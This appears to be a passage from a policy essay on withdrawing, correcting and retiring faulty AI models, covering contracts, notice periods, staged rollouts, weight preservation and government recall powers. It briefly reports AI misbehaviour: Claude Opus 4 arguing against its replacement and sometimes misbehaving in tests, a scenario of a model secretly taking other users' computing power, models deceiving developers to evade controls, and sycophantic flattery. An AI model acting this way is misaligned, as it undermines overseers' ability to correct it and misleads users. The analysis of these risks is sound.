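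A developer can feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model too soon to avoid breaching its contracts. A promise of 99.9 percent uptime allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, so withdrawing a model for three days would break it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that contracts make an exception for emergencies. The exception protects the developer, but the customer still loses the service, so the fallback matters as much as the contract.

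Developers could pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance every year of having to withdraw a model at a cost of $200 million. If a pool covers three quarters of the loss, each developer contributes an average of $15 million a year, and withdrawing a model costs it only $50 million. But a developer with this insurance has less reason to test its models carefully before release. The pool would also struggle if all five models had the same fault, because it would owe $750 million, or ten years of contributions.

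### What have developers and governments adopted?

Developers now use several of these tools. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went only to approved organisations such as cyber-defenders. The public got Claude Fable 5, which passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. OpenAI's notice policy already has an exception for safety, and OpenAI restricts sensitive conversations in a similar way, by rerouting them.

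The tools still have gaps. On June 12, three days after the public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The order may have been unwise, but the episode shows that a developer can apply a narrow restriction only if it has already built the tools to do so.

Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume. California and New York have laws on serious incidents, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, their definitions include cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. But reporting an incident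 doesn't provide a fallback. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) still listed deployment corrections as an unsolved problem in a version updated in 2025.

### How long should the old version stay available?

Keeping the old version available is probably the easiest way to reduce opposition, but it leaves the fault in use, and new customers can start to depend on the old version. If the number of customers who depend on it grows by 5 percent a month, that number will be about 80 percent higher after a year.

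An operator can stop that growth by closing the old version to new customers on the day it releases the correction. It then has to decide how long existing customers may stay. Suppose the fault does h dollars of harm a month, and rushing costs customers K/T dollars when they have T months to move. The total cost is

hT + K/T

which is lowest when T = √(K/h). If rushing costs customers $3.6 million with one month's notice and the fault does $100,000 of harm a month, the best period is six months. If the fault does $10 million of harm a month, the best period is 18 days. Because of the square root, a fault that is 100 times worse justifies a period only ten times shorter.

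The formula puts customers' expenses and other people's injuries on the same scale, which many people would reject when the injuries are serious. It also assumes that customers use the time they get. Kim's study of open-source projects suggests that many don't, since most of the changes came after the shutdown date. An operator could prompt them by switching the old version off for an hour each week during the notice period, so that a firm finds out that it depends on that version while it can still get it back.

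A schedule based on this reasoning might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Access to the old version | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Needless apologies | Up to 12 months | No new customers |
| Moderate | Flattery about everyday decisions | About three months | No new customers; a clear warning to existing ones |
| Serious | Poor handling of people in crisis | Two to four weeks | Only for uses that don't trigger the fault; other requests go to the corrected model |
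| Critical | Help with making a biological weapon | None | Fallback only, with supervised exceptions where withdrawal would endanger lives |

The exact periods are a matter of judgement, but it is more important that the operator publish the schedule before anyone finds a fault. Dependents would then argue about a rule for every model instead of a decision about their favourite one. They would still have a reason to argue that a serious fault is only moderate, so someone other than the operator's sales staff should classify it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest learning from Toyota's production line, where any worker can trigger a pause.

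### Making the change itself cheaper

Small, frequent updates provoke fewer complaints than a large one, but they may break more software in total. If each of 12 monthly updates breaks 1 percent of working tasks, and the failures are independent, about 11 percent of tasks will fail at least once during the year. A single yearly update that breaks 4 percent would break fewer. Each small update also needs a safety assessment, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that skipping it is risky. Frequent updates therefore suit operators and customers that have largely automated their tests.

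Releasing a correction in stages catches mistakes before they reach everyone. If a correction goes to 1 percent of 10 million users and introduces a new fault that affects one user in 10,000, the operator can expect ten cases instead of the 1,000 a full release would cause. Meanwhile, everyone else keeps the old fault. If the correction reaches 1 percent of users at the start of the first week, a total of 10 percent at the start of the second, half at the start of the third and everyone at the start of the fourth, users wait an average of about 2.4 weeks for it. For a serious fault, it would make sense to start with the users most at risk from it.

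Advance notice has a similar drawback, and it can also reveal how to exploit the fault. Software companies deal with this by telling affected suppliers about a security flaw before they tell the public. An operator could likewise warn hospitals and power companies, without explaining why, that a model may become unavailable.

An emergency exception is necessary, but an operator could use it to avoid giving notice of an ordinary product decision. It would be harder to misuse if the operator had to name the fault publicly within a few days and submit its evidence to an outside auditor. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. That is enough time to switch to a working fallback, but not to build one.

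### Keeping formats, memories and alternatives

Most businesses need an assistant's answers to keep working in their software after an update. An operator could set a compatibility target, such as breaking no more than 1 percent of a published set of tests for dates, tables and calls to other programs. This could help a lot because GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score for following instructions in Xu and Wu's tests came almost entirely from small differences in formatting.

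The tests that an operator promises its system will keep passing should cover the form of an answer and leave its content free to change. If customers could add any test they liked, a company whose AI tutor is meant to be encouraging might add one that requires praise for every essay, and the operator would then have to preserve the sycophancy it was trying to remove.

For individuals, the equivalent is being able to take memories and settings to a new model. Someone who has spent a year telling an assistant about a chronic illness shouldn't have to start again. But this would probably satisfy only some of the people attached to a model. In Wu's study, far more posts mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with GPT-4o than personalised help or shared history.

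Portable memories can also carry a fault into the corrected model. If a user's saved instructions tell the assistant to always take their side, the corrected model may start to flatter them again. An operator could transfer facts and tone preferences but check saved instructions for requests that would bring back the fault. Portability also makes it easier for users to switch to a rival whose model still has the fault, so it gives them more freedom but doesn't necessarily make them safer.

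A business can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready. Suppose the hospital group sends 5 percent of its bookings to another company's agent every day, and has checked that this agent can handle 1,000 a day. If the main agent were withdrawn and staff booked another 800, 200 of the 2,000 daily appointments would go unbooked, compared with 1,200 without the second agent. After three days the backlog would be 600 instead of 3,600, and the hospitals would have much less reason to demand the faulty agent back.

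The second supplier costs money, may be less safe than the first, and may have the same fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model secretly takes computing power from other users, and its developer won't restore earlier versions until it knows whether they would do the same. The most critical services therefore need a fallback that doesn't use a similar model. For the hospitals, that means enough trained staff to book urgent appointments.

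### Keeping the weights of retired models

Retirement feels less final if the model still exists. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences, without committing to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

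The commitments are partly about safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid replacement. Anthropic hopes a less drastic form of retirement will reduce such behaviour. It also mentions, more speculatively, that models may have interests of their own. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who valued particular models. The company then published a guide to moving between models.

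Storing a retired model's weights does little for users who miss it, because they still can't use it. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, but it is exploring ways to make some retired ones available to the public again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company's commitments as going beyond anything at other AI companies, but wrote that users still need some practical way to access earlier models.

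Preserving the old model lets the operator restore it if a correction turns out to be harmful, and lets researchers compare the two versions. However, people may campaign for the old model's return, and its weights could be stolen. These risks seem worth taking if the model's fault is minor. If the model helps people make weapons, the operator could keep the weights offline for research and rule out any return to public use, or destroy them if it can't protect them.

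### Could governments take over the decision?

The measures so far leave the operator to decide whether to correct a model. The operator may hesitate because it will lose revenue and take the blame, so some laws would let a public authority decide.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable let the Commission use these powers from August 2, 2026, but gave providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to meet their obligations. The Act separately requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a stop button or something similar.

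The United States had no comparable law by early December 2026, but members of Congress had proposed several:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).
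- The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, as King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its two original sponsors, released a revised version in November.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
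- The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the bill would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Most of these powers are for catastrophes. A model that flatters its users or encourages emotional reliance would probably not meet the threshold, so its operator would still have to make the correction and take the blame.

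Legal power to stop an AI system doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI, and found no workable way to stop the system in about 80 percent of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening. The obstacle was mostly a lack of legal or institutional means for informational, economic and social harms, and a lack of technical means for physical harms and AI agents. The 80 percent figure may be too high for AI systems in general, because a system stopped in time may never cause a reportable incident. Still, the results suggest that new legal powers will help least with AI agents unless developers also have to build ways to stop them.

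### Less blame, or a new place to lobby?

An order to correct a fault can make the correction easier for a developer if it covers every model with that fault. In the earlier example of a correction that drives away subscribers, such an order would save the developer $5 million a month, because its rivals would have to make the same change. Its staff could also tell angry customers that the developer had no choice.

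The June order did little of this. It applied to one company's models, and Anthropic said that other public models had comparable abilities. Anthropic described the bypass that had worried the government as narrow and already known. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After training a classifier to block the bypass, it restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, so the episode can't show how dependents would react to an order against a model they had used for years.

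They would probably lobby whoever could lift the order. Such lobbying can work, as when European publishers persuaded the European Commission to investigate Google's spam rule. The AI Act also lets the Commission close a case by accepting a provider's commitments to reduce a risk, so a developer and its largest customers could negotiate over those commitments. In the United States, the official who could stop a model might serve a government that uses it for military or intelligence work.

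Developers also lobby over the government's powers to intervene. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A developer can sincerely want limits on a power that a government might misuse, but it also benefits commercially from those limits.

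Lobbying would do less harm if the law let only technical evaluators decide whether a fault exists and how serious it is. Those who depend on the model would still have a say in how quickly to withdraw it, who needs an exception and what fallback they get. The UK's rule for Google similarly lets publishers complain about a ranking change's side effects but not its purpose. To protect users and developers from politically motivated orders, an emergency order could expire after 30 days unless the government published enough evidence to renew it.

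### Models that nobody can recall

A developer cannot fully use any of these powers on a model whose weights are public, because it no longer controls the copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan for this reason, and they advise developers to keep control of access to dangerous models.

Governments would still have some influence, because most large-scale AI services run in data centres that belong to cloud companies. A government could order those companies to stop hosting a faulty model, which would end its use in many popular products. It couldn't stop people from running copies on their own computers, and it couldn't easily stop the model's use in countries that ignored the order.

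Open weights also protect people and firms that depend on a model from the operator's bad decisions. A firm with its own copy is never forced to retire it, and a user can keep a companion for as long as the hardware lasts. This freedom does little harm if the model's worst fault is clumsy writing. But the developer has to decide whether to release the weights before knowing what faults will be found later, and it can't reverse the decision if one of them turns out to be critical.
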